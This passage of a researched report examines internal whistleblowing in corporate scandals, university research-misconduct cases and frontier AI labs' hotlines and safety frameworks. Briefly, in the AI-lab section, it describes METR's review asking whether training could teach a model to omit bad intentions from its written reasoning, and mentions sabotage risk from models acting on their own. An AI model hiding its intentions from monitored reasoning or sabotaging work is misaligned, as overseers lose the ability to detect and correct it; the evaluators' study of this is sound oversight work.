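| Enron | The chairman, the general counsel and the outside law firm | The board had approved the partnerships, and the firm had advised Enron on them | 2 months |
| Danske Bank | Executives, legal and compliance staff | The branch was very profitable, and the chief executive had overseen it | 4 years |
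| Wells Fargo | Managers, lawyers and human resources staff | Many answered to the executive who defended the sales goals | 9 years |
| FTX | Mainly the chief compliance officer | He allegedly took part in the misconduct | Under 3 years |
| Theranos | The founder and the president | Both took part in the fraud | 18 months |
| WorldCom | The audit committee | Its members had no part in the false entries | About 2 weeks |

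The times run from the main warning described above (for Wells Fargo, the 2004 report) to the first major public exposure. The warning did not always lead to the exposure. Enron's time was only two months because the company was already close to collapse.

These cases only partly support the lesson that warnings about executives should go to independent directors. Enron's audit committee heard about Watkins's concerns, Danske's audit committee received a list of Wilkinson's allegations in April 2014, and Wells Fargo's committee had EthicsLine figures for years. In all three cases, the directors were also assured that someone was dealing with the problem. At WorldCom, by contrast, the committee heard from the people who had found the problem, could question the responsible executive in their presence, and had to decide for itself.

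Cooper's evidence was also easier to act on. She had the accounting entries, and the question was whether the costs qualified as investments. Watkins had rumours, and Danske's executives could treat Wilkinson's evidence as a sign of weak procedures, which is less alarming than a crime. Danske's internal auditors quickly confirmed part of his warning, just as Cooper's team established the facts at WorldCom, so having good auditors isn't enough to ensure that a company acts on a warning.

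Timing may have mattered as much as structure. Enron had collapsed six months earlier, the SEC was already questioning WorldCom, and the company had just replaced Andersen with an auditor that had no past approval of the accounts to defend. One success and five failures are too few cases to show which of these differences was decisive. WorldCom's internal reporting also had flaws, since the false entries covered five quarters and the accounting staff who had made them did not stop the fraud.

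These failures suggest several safeguards. Whoever sets the scope of an inquiry should have no connection to the conduct under investigation, and should compare the final report with the original complaint line by line to catch any omitted allegations. A company should count complaints by cause as well as by offender. The audit committee should see every proposed settlement with an employee who has alleged serious misconduct, and every planned legal threat against one, before the company's lawyers proceed. At FTX, this rule would have revealed the pattern of payments after the first two or three, provided there were independent directors to see it.

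### Warnings that leave no scandal

These cases can't show how often internal warnings fail, because scandals, like sentencing records and shareholder lawsuits, leave out the problems that boards fixed early. WorldCom is famous because the fraud was already enormous when Cooper found it.

Scandals are also poor evidence about causes unless we can compare them with cases in which warnings worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each receive a true and serious warning, and that 800 act on it and 200 do not. Fifty of the 200 become scandals, and in 60% of those scandals the warning went to someone who depended on the accused. Assume that the 60% figure also holds for all 200 failures.

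| Share of *successful* warnings that went to a dependent recipient | Failure rate with a dependent recipient | Failure rate with an independent recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| 10% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The choice of recipient makes no difference in the first row, while in the second a dependent recipient makes failure six times as likely. The 50 scandals would look the same in both, so even a complete set of official reports on them could not show which row is closer to the truth. Apart from the scandals, there is good reason to believe the second row, because people seldom investigate themselves well.

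Hindsight adds to the problem. After a collapse, investigators search millions of documents for ignored warnings, and in a large company they will probably find some. The executives who received those warnings also received many others, some of which were mistaken. Watkins's letter is easier to recognise as important now than it was in August 2001.

The official accounts also come from people with something to protect. In 2002, a committee of Enron's board published an investigation that criticised both Andersen and Vinson & Elkins. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen replied that the report was a "self-review" meant to shield the company's leaders and directors by blaming others. Andersen had its own reasons to object, but the same doubt applies to the account by Wells Fargo's directors. The documents quoted in these reports, such as the 2004 memo and the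 agreed limits on the Enron review, are more reliable than the reports' conclusions about who was to blame.

A better sample would start from warnings instead of scandals, so that it included the warnings that worked. A regulator or a group of companies could record every internal report about a senior executive on the day it arrives, along with who received it, and check three years later what had happened.

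## Research misconduct reports in universities and what happened to those who made them

A university laboratory is often a handful of people who depend on one senior scientist. This principal investigator wins the grants, decides whose names go on a paper and writes the references that junior members need for their next job. Few outsiders can judge whether an experiment was honest, and most people in the lab believe in its work. Frontier AI labs share some of these features, so what happens to scientists who report a colleague is relevant to them.

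The evidence is less one-sided than a list of scandals would be. American universities have had to follow federal rules on misconduct complaints since 1989, and the government has paid for surveys of witnesses, whistleblowers and people who were wrongly accused.

### From an allegation to a federal finding

The rules cover research that the US Public Health Service funds, largely through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees them. Research misconduct means fabrication (making up data), falsification (manipulating or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism. A case can go through five steps:

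1. **Allegation.** Someone tells the university, usually its research integrity officer, or ORI.
2. **Assessment.** The officer checks whether the allegation fits the definition and is credible and specific enough to pursue.
3. **Inquiry.** The university secures the notebooks and data, and decides whether the evidence justifies a full investigation.
4. **Investigation.** A committee examines the records, interviews people and decides whether misconduct is more likely than not.
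5. **Federal review.** ORI reviews the university's report and may make its own finding. The penalty is often a ban on federal funding for several years, which the scientist can contest.

A university investigates its own scientists, whose grants help fund it. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) interviewed 102 research integrity officers for *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases* and found that 36% were also vice presidents. That position gives them access to the university's top leaders, but also a stake in its reputation.

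The current rules, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. Universities had another year to comply, according to the National Law Review, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) asked them to submit their new policies by 30 April 2026. The revision extends the time limit for an inquiry from 60 to 90 days and for an investigation from 120 to 180 days. It also clarifies that authorship disputes and reusing one's own text are not plagiarism. After universities and others objected, ORI dropped many of the changes it had first proposed.

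The longer deadlines may be realistic, since a committee might have to check years of data. But they also prolong the time a case is open, which is when both whistleblowers and accused scientists suffer most.

### How often scientists see misconduct

The best-known survey of witnesses to suspected research misconduct is one that Gallup ran for ORI. The results appeared in *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) and in a Nature article, *Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008). Gallup wrote to 4,298 principal investigators with NIH grants, each from a different department, and 2,212 gave usable answers. The survey asked what suspected misconduct they had seen in their own department over the past three academic years.

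Of these scientists, 192 (8.7%) described 265 incidents. Two reviewers removed 64 incidents that did not meet the federal definition, leaving 201 incidents described by 164 scientists (7.4%). The removed incidents included conflicts of interest and problems with research on human subjects. A scientist who reported one of these as research misconduct would probably have had the complaint turned away, as happened to many Danish public employees whose cases fell outside the whistleblowing law.

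Wells estimates that NIH-funded scientists together see about 4,650 incidents a year, or 2,325 if nobody who ignored the questionnaire had seen any. The University of Wisconsin–Madison publicised the lower figure as "up to 2,300", with about 1,000 going unreported. Both estimates count observations, so an incident seen by two scientists is counted twice. Gallup avoided this in its sample by surveying one person per department, but multiplying the result by all 155,000 NIH-funded scientists reintroduces the double counting.

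A newer survey suggests that witnesses miss most misconduct. In the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity (Gopalakrishna et al., 2022), 6,813 researchers answered questions about their own conduct. The questions about fraud used randomised response, so no single answer was incriminating. About 4% had fabricated data at least once in the previous three years, and about 4% had falsified data. Roughly half said they often engaged in at least one questionable practice short of fraud.

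If 4% of researchers fabricate data, a department of 40 has about an 80% chance of containing at least one fabricator (1 − 0.96⁴⁰). Yet only 7.4% of the American investigators had seen misconduct of any kind in their department. The comparison is loose, because the countries, fields and years differ and only about a fifth of the invited Dutch researchers completed the survey. Randomised response can also exaggerate rare behaviour if some people misunderstand the instructions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that reporting in science often fails at the first step because nobody sees the misconduct, since a person can invent data alone.

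### How often they report it

Wells asked what had happened to each incident.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent reported it to the institution | 49 | 24% |
| Someone else reported it | 67 | 33% |
| Nobody reported it | 75 | 37% |
| Unknown or no answer | 10 | 5% |

Respondents reported 49 of the 124 incidents (40%) that no one else was known to have reported. This excludes 67 incidents that someone else reported, since a witness has less reason to act if a colleague already has, and 10 with an unknown outcome or no answer. The usual summary, that scientists reported 58% of incidents, includes those 67. Some of the 75 incidents counted as unreported may also have been reported in confidence without the respondent's knowledge.

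Among witnesses who had read their institution's misconduct policy, 71% described an incident that somebody had reported, compared with 42% of those who had not. This gap is weaker evidence for training than it appears, because most of it comes from reports by *other* people, which the witness's own reading is very unlikely to have caused. Among witnesses whose incident nobody else reported, 33 of the 66 who had read the policy (50%) made a report, compared with 8 of the 29 who had not (28%). That difference is still sizeable, but it may arise because people who have already decided to report a colleague have a good reason to read the policy first.

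A bigger weakness, for anyone interested in junior staff, is that 94% of the survey's respondents held senior posts and all had won their own grants. They often suspected people junior to them. Postdoctoral fellows were involved in 26% of the incidents and graduate students in 16%, compared with 21% for full professors and senior scientists. A graduate student who suspects the head of the lab has much more to lose, and Gallup didn't survey any graduate students. The 40% figure may therefore be too high for junior staff.

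ORI hears about few of these incidents. If scientists saw 2,325 a year and 58% reached a university official, universities would have received about 1,350 reports a year. From 1994 to 2003, ORI averaged 34 new cases and 13 findings of misconduct a year. Some of the difference comes from the double counting, and some of the incidents may not have involved federally funded research. Universities may also have correctly dismissed many reports at an early stage, or buried them, and the totals are consistent with either.

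The share of allegations that are substantiated depends heavily on whether one counts every allegation received or only the cases closed. ORI made a finding in about 39% of the cases it closed, but Wells says that only about 6% of the allegations it received were substantiated. If 13 findings a year were 6% of allegations, ORI received more than 200 allegations a year, most of which never became cases. The other 94% were not necessarily false, because an allegation can fail for lack of detail or jurisdiction.

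### Who goes through with a complaint

Greene and colleagues asked the integrity officers about the last person who had come to them. Seventy-seven described someone who went on to make a formal allegation, and 71% of these complainants held higher-status positions, such as professor or scientist. Another 11 officers had dealt only with people who considered making an allegation but did not. In that small group, 55% were junior, and the most common situation was a junior person with doubts about a senior one.

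Eleven cases can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with junior scientists giving up more often. How these first conversations go may contribute. Of the officers, 93% warned people that officers would have to follow up on any material information about misconduct, so a student who wants only advice can start a case by giving too much detail. Only 14% said their university had a policy of assigning complainants an adviser. Forty-two of the 102 had at some point told a person to go home and think it over before filing, which can be sensible advice, but a nervous student could easily take it as a hint not to file.

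The scientists in Gallup's survey suggested protected or anonymous reporting more often than any other way to increase reporting. But of the people Greene and colleagues interviewed who had made an allegation, 91% gave their name at the first contact, whereas about half of reports to corporate hotlines are anonymous. Anonymity also offers little protection in a lab of five people.

### What happened to the whistleblowers

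ORI commissioned the first systematic study of how reporting misconduct affected whistleblowers, Research Triangle Institute's *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995). A companion survey covered scientists whom investigators had cleared in unrelated cases. The Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity*, which reports the results, describes the whistleblowers as people whose allegations had been upheld.

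| Consequence | 68 whistleblowers | 54 cleared scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative consequence | More than two thirds | Three in five |
| Ostracised by colleagues | One in four | One in five |
| Lost research support | One in five | One in six (lost or delayed) |

Two in five whistleblowers also came under pressure to drop the allegation or faced a countercharge of misconduct. A few lost their jobs or missed a promotion. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* reports that about 10%, which would be seven people, suffered significant consequences such as dismissal or loss of support.

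These figures describe unusually successful whistleblowers, since investigators had agreed with them. People whose universities wrongly dismissed their complaints are not in the sample and probably fared worse. The sample is also small. Even if its 68 people had been chosen at random, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The two columns are surprisingly similar, and with groups this small, chance could explain the differences. Much of the harm may therefore come from being involved in a case at all, on either side. According to the Office of Research Integrity, officials at the institution were the main source of severe harm to the cleared scientists, and for 90% of those who suffered any harm, it began during the inquiry or investigation. Whistleblowers' problems were also most likely to arise while the case was under way. A university could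 help both groups by finishing quickly and telling fewer people.

Three quarters of the whistleblowers who suffered retaliation said they would report misconduct again. Among those whose careers were harmed most, fewer than 18% said they would be unwilling to. But all of these respondents had already been willing to report once and had then been proved right, so their answers are little evidence about colleagues who saw the retaliation and decided to keep quiet.

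The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) tried to repeat the study. In *Evaluating the Impact on Whistleblowers Who Report Research Misconduct*, it announced interviews with whistleblowers from closed cases, to be completed in 2009. But by then officials read the confidentiality rules, which were meant to protect whistleblowers, so strictly that ORI could not give researchers a list of names. Greene and colleagues tried several other ways to find whistleblowers, failed, and interviewed integrity officers instead.

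Later evidence comes mostly from interviews and small samples. De Peuter and Storms (2021) review it in *Whistleblowing in Science* and find that 15% to 43% of whistleblowers, depending on the study, came under some pressure to drop their allegations. The 1995 survey concluded that long-term damage was rare, but De Peuter and Storms cite newer work in which colleagues stigmatised whistleblowers even after the allegations proved true. They also report high rates of depression and anxiety, but warn that these figures come mainly from other kinds of workplace, and sometimes only from people who went public.

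### When a true report destroys the reporter's own work

Junior scientists who report misconduct can suffer even if nobody retaliates against them. At the University of Wisconsin, graduate students reported the head of their lab for falsifying data, and the university closed the lab. The students could continue elsewhere, but most had to start almost from scratch, and three left research after spending a combined 16 years on it.

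David Marx, a research assistant at Harvard, lost all three of his publications when Harvard found that his supervisor had committed fraud. He later worked in the Netherlands with the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who turned out to have invented data on a huge scale. Marx had done nothing wrong in either case, but he had to retract seven more papers.

A ban on retaliation can't help here, because the harm comes from the report being true. Money and time would help the people left behind, for example through a guaranteed year of funding and a new supervisor. De Peuter and Storms oppose a formal duty to report misconduct until whistleblowers have better protection. These cases lend that position some support, because a duty would be hardest on the students with the fewest resources.

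Whistleblowers who report research fraud occasionally receive money under the False Claims Act, but too rarely for a student to rely on it. One who exposed scientific fraud at Duke University received $33.8 million in 2019.

### Outsiders who check published work

Many of the best-known recent cases began with people who had no connection to the lab. Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, used only published figures to find duplicated and altered images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. After he wrote a blog post about them, the institute said in January 2024 that it would seek to retract six papers and correct 31 others.

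Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, reported signs of altered data in papers by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. Testing that suspicion required internal records, and Harvard's investigators could compare the published data with earlier versions of the files, which the bloggers didn't have. The university revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. She denies misconduct.

Outsiders avoid some of the risks insiders face because the accused doesn't control their salary or references, but the accused can still sue them. Gino sued the Data Colada authors for defamation, and a judge dismissed those claims in 2024. In Times Higher Education's *Science whistleblowers need better support*, a scientist who went through a defamation case after questioning published images warns that such cases are long and make defendants less willing to speak. His own case also forced the other side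 to disclose documents showing that the researchers had privately acknowledged misconduct in the first image he had questioned.

Internal reporting still matters in science, despite these cases. Three junior researchers in Stapel's department gathered the evidence that ended his career in 2011. Outsiders can spot a reused image or an impossible average, but competent fabrication may leave no trace in the published paper.

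Universities can also fairly reply that they handle internal cases in confidence and that nobody writes about the ones that went well. De Peuter and Storms note that a university may punish a scientist without announcing it, which can leave the false impression that nothing happened. Drawing on ORI's own experience, Pascal observed in *Complainant Issues in Research Misconduct* (2006) that universities and ORI rarely identify misconduct themselves, so formal cases depended on complainants. Unlike these internal cases, an outsider's accusation is often public from the first day. Suppose complainants inside universities exposed 80 frauds and outsiders 20, but the press covered a tenth of the first group and all of the second. Outsiders would then account for 20 of the 28 cases covered, or 71%.

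This reply is a good reason not to generalize from the famous cases, but it isn't evidence that the unseen ones went well. Universities could provide that evidence without naming anyone, by publishing how many allegations they received, how many came from their own staff and students, how far each went and how long it took. ORI names scientists when it finds misconduct, but its findings don't include allegations that a university rejected at the start.

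Outside detection also depends on publication. Once a journal article is published, thousands of strangers can notice a mistake in it, for years afterwards and without anyone's permission. When a team keeps its data and results to itself, detection depends on insiders or on someone with a right to inspect the records. Those insiders are often the junior people who seem most likely to give up before filing a complaint.

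## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI labs

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, which lists the risks they test for and what they must do when a model reaches a specified level of risk. An employee might use an internal hotline to report that a colleague skipped one of those tests, or that managers misled an outside evaluator about the results.

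Research on hotlines mostly covers theft, harassment and falsified financial accounts. Its findings may not all apply to reports of a skipped safety test, because AI labs meet only some of the conditions those findings depend on.

### Large companies with small circles of knowledge

Frontier AI labs are no longer all small, though people often describe them as small, secretive and driven by a mission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). They include Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, which are, or belong to, some of the largest firms in the world.

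Until July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with all staff who held regular clearance. Under the current version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of the cleared staff. Anthropic gave its "ongoing growth" as one reason for restricting its most sensitive risk information.

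The group who know a particular fact can be much smaller than that. One example comes from *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Nobody has suggested that anyone misreported the survey, but if someone had misreported it, the obvious witnesses would have been those 16 people and whoever compiled their answers.

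Frontier AI labs are still partly secretive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports the companies' own answers to a survey. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements with staff could restrict some public disclosures about AI safety, but not reports to regulators or within the company. Anthropic said its agreements contained no such restrictions. On paper, confidentiality terms allow staff at all three companies to use an internal hotline. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the terms may even encourage staff to use it by making it riskier to go to the press.

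Employees also notice how companies treat public critics. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Meta, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. OpenAI had public disputes in 2024 over non-disparagement terms and equity clawback clauses.

Even without such clauses, employees who hold shares have more money to lose by speaking up. The study of unemployment benefits suggests that people complain less when dismissal costs them more, and an employee with unvested shares in a fast-growing lab could lose far more than unemployment benefits would replace. A report that delays a launch might also lower the value of the shares. But someone who has already sold shares may be able to afford to lose the job. The net effect on lab staff is unknown.

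### Who can see a skipped test

About a third of the tips in ACFE's fraud survey came from outsiders such as customers and vendors. A supplier can tell when a purchasing manager wants a kickback, but a chatbot user can't tell whether the company finished its safety tests.

In one example, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model between testing and release, and that the summary it published with the model had not mentioned them. The changes may have been as trivial as the company says, but customers had no way of discovering them. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety testers had finished their work only after it had deployed its model broadly within the company.

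Testers can partly replace customers and vendors. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

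METR, an outsider, found the problem behind that correction without any hotline, by asking a specific question and then asking for evidence. But METR was working at the lab's invitation, was bound by a nondisclosure agreement, and at the time of writing had managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. An outside tester who finds something worrying also needs somewhere to report it. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies protected research collaborators and suppliers from retaliation, while OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors.

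Outsiders cannot check a lab's test logs as they can check published research. A lab therefore depends more on its own staff to report problems than a retailer or a university does.

### When the company gains from the breach

The frauds in ACFE's data are mostly thefts from the employer, so the employer and the person reporting the theft both want the thief identified. A skipped safety test may benefit the lab by saving it two weeks in a race with its competitors, and in that respect it is closer to the sales practices at Wells Fargo.

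Fraud is illegal and most people recognise it, but a breach of a safety framework can be hard to identify because the rules are often vague. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. If a framework requires a "strong argument" that a risk is contained, two honest engineers can disagree about whether the company has broken the rule.

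A company can also change its framework. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger line. If a lab drops a promise before doing what the promise forbade, it has broken no rule that an employee could cite.

Anthropic's policy also allows it to argue that its models add little risk beyond what other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. An employee could correctly report that the remaining danger is high without identifying any noncompliance.

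### What California now requires

California has removed part of this difficulty. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Large developers must also write a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaches its own framework can be breaking state law.

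| Feature | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Who may report | "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law |
| Standard of belief | Good faith |
| Anonymity | The channel must accept anonymous reports |
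| Feedback | Monthly updates to the reporter on the investigation and the response |
| Leadership | Quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except those the report implicates |

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) gives the intervals. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no equivalent, and the EU directive allows about three months for feedback. The quarterly summary may matter most, because it makes it harder for one executive to hide a complaint from the whole board.

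SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers a narrow group of employees. An engineer who maintains servers might notice that nobody ran a test, but would not be covered if the job involves no responsibility for safety risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees who report a violation of any law, whether to a government agency or within the company. Since SB 53 makes some framework breaches violations of law, the engineer's report would probably qualify under section 1102.5. A report of a danger that breaks no law would not qualify, and SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from covered employees.

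Monthly updates also work only if the reporter comes back to read them, and most anonymous reporters at a typical NAVEX client don't. The updates can't make an investigation competent either, since a company could send the same message every month.

Enforcement is modest. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, and if they win, it may have to pay their legal fees.

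The public will see little of what happens. From 2027, California will publish information on safety incidents each year, but only as anonymised totals. According to a California Assembly analysis, companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally. Anthropic supported the bill, and several industry groups opposed it or wanted it amended.

### Lawsuits and fines can't measure success here

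Stubben and Welch judged hotlines by later lawsuits and fines, which happen only if someone who was harmed sues or a regulator finds out. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies, alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. But if a lab skips a test of whether its model can help someone build biological weapons, nobody is harmed unless someone later misuses the model, and even then a court might struggle to connect the harm to the skipped test.

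The institute's index also covers only nine companies, and a researcher would need hundreds to detect an effect as small as the one in Stubben and Welch's draft.

Better measures would come from inside the lab. An auditor could pick 20 required tests at random and check whether staff completed each one before the launch. If several tests were missing and nobody had reported any of them, the lab would have evidence that its hotline was missing violations, which it could not get from even a decade of lawsuits.

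### Anonymity among sixteen people

Anonymity offers little protection in a group as small as the 16 staff who answered Anthropic's survey. A manager who thought one of them was ten times as likely to complain as each of the others would put the chance that this person wrote an anonymous complaint at 40%. Among the 200 people who may read an unredacted risk report, the same suspicion would put the chance at 5%. Because Anthropic shares these reports with hundreds of people, anonymity gives whistleblowers some protection, although less than when everyone with regular clearance could read them.

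Security measures can reduce that cover further. Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse information on all its critical development work for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders". A lab has good reason to do this because a disloyal employee could steal a model. But the same information could show who opened a document the day before an anonymous report quoted it. It could also help a reporter, because an investigator could confirm in minutes that a test never ran. Employees would have more reason to trust such a system if investigators were the only people who could search it in connection with a report.

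The research on random audits also suggests holding some inspections whether or not anyone has complained. Anthropic says it will commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. A review scheduled regardless of complaints can examine a suspicious test without exposing any employee, though someone with an urgent concern can't wait a year for it.

### Who receives the report and who can act on it

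In the corporate scandals, warnings often went to people who depended on the accused or had a stake in the conduct. This conflict of interest, which can cause internal reporting to fail, exists to varying degrees at AI labs.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, anonymous reports go to this officer through a NAVEX system. The officer may therefore receive complaints that are partly about their own decision to approve a launch.

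The company lets staff choose another recipient, and at least one of the options is an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, including those that investigators rejected. These safeguards are better than the arrangements at Enron or FTX. But a board member can also be an executive, so the rules don't guarantee that anyone independent reads the complaint itself instead of a summary.

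The Future of Life Institute scored each company's written policy out of 10 on dozens of features, six of which are in the table. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0 on all six.

| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for reports about executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
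| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for at least 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular measurement of outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent certification of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores measure documents, so a zero may mean only that the company publishes nothing on the subject. The 2026 scores are also roughly the reverse of what the companies themselves reported a few months earlier. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that its policy had no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving reports, while Google DeepMind claimed a full set of deadlines and a right to escalate if the company missed them. OpenAI may have revised its policy since then, and Google DeepMind's deadlines may be in internal documents that the scorers couldn't see.

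OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. xAI's answer deserves some doubt, because it listed lawyers, human resources, managers and public authorities as recipients of reports, but no board members. xAI also said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations.

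Even a good investigator needs someone with the power to stop a launch. The institute says that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Either company could still go ahead with a launch after an investigator upheld a report about it.

### Does a shared mission help people speak?

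Many people join a lab because they believe in its stated mission, which could make them more willing to speak up. OpenAI's recent history offers some support for this. The Future of Life Institute describes a series of resignations over safety and a "Right-to-Warn" movement in June 2024 that called for stronger whistleblower rights. People who give up a well-paid job over safety would probably also care about a skipped safety test.

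The same events could also mean that staff did not trust the internal channels, because fewer of them might have resigned or gone public if they had. A shared mission can also make an objection look like disloyalty, or persuade people that a small breach is acceptable because a less careful rival would otherwise win. At Theranos, the director George Shultz believed the founder over his own grandson, an employee who had raised concerns about the company's blood tests.

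*Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees. It reports that many didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Interviewees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

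The two fears reported in the interviews, futility and retaliation, are the same ones that employees report in ordinary companies, so the interviews don't show that a mission makes either fear worse. The interviews also come from campaigners, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a campaign. A fair test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare safety staff with other employees of the same lab who believe less strongly in its mission.

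Recent disputes give little more guidance. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, and said the reason was sexual discrimination. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes this. Like outsiders, colleagues can't see the evidence, so both cases may discourage them from raising concerns, whatever the truth.

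### What labs have disclosed about use

Frontier labs publish almost nothing about how often staff use their hotlines. When the campaign for publication began in July 2025, *Call on AI Companies* reported that five of six leading companies did not even publish their whistleblowing policies. By December, AIWI put the number at four, after Anthropic published its policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not yet published the policies that cover other kinds of misconduct.

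Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

The only published count of reports is in an appendix to METR's 2025 review. METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about Anthropic's report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. The count is self-reported and covers only one topic.

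Benchmarks from ordinary companies give a rough idea of how surprising a year with no reports would be. The next table applies two of them to an imaginary lab of 3,000 people and to the 200 people at Anthropic who may read unredacted risk reports. NAVEX's median is 1.65 reports per 100 employees a year. The rate for Safecall's technology clients is 0.1 per 100, counting only reports made through Safecall's own channels. No benchmark has a category for AI safety, so the table uses the shares for workplace safety (8.1% of the reports in Stubben and Welch's data) and accounting (2.3% in NAVEX's), which, like AI safety testing, few employees can see. The chance of a year with no reports comes from the same Poisson calculation as for accounting reports.

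| Report rate and safety share | 3,000 people: reports a year | 3,000 people: chance of none | 200 people: reports a year | 200 people: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVEX median, 8.1% | 4.0 | 2% | 0.27 | 77% |
| NAVEX median, 2.3% | 1.1 | 32% | 0.08 | 93% |
| Safecall technology rate, 8.1% | 0.24 | 78% | 0.02 | 98% |
| Safecall technology rate, 2.3% | 0.07 | 93% | Under 0.01 | Over 99% |

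For the whole lab, the expected number of reports ranges from four a year in the top row to one every 14 years in the bottom row. A year without reports would therefore be alarming at the top row's rate but normal at the bottom row's. If a director starts with a 50% suspicion that no safety report would ever get through, one year without reports should raise it to 76% on the second row's figures, but only to 52% on the bottom row's.

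In every row of the table, the 200 readers would probably report nothing. If a fact appears only in the unredacted reports, a hotline that works as well as an ordinary company's would probably receive nothing about it for years. Anthropic's zero reports are therefore equally weak evidence that it is complying and that its staff are afraid to report.

Lab employees might report more often than these benchmarks suggest, because they constantly discuss safety at work. But much of that discussion would never reach a hotline. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a forum for general concerns and an emergency alert system alongside the anonymous channel. If staff use the forum freely, few anonymous reports are a good sign, so a lab that wants to convince outsiders should publish figures for all three.

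Surveys could distinguish between the two explanations. AIWI has invited people who work in AI to complete an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University, but it does not appear to have published any results. Volunteers recruited by a whistleblowing organisation are also likely to differ from other lab staff. Ideally, an outside firm would survey every employee, and the response rate and totals would be made public.

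### The strongest case for a lab hotline

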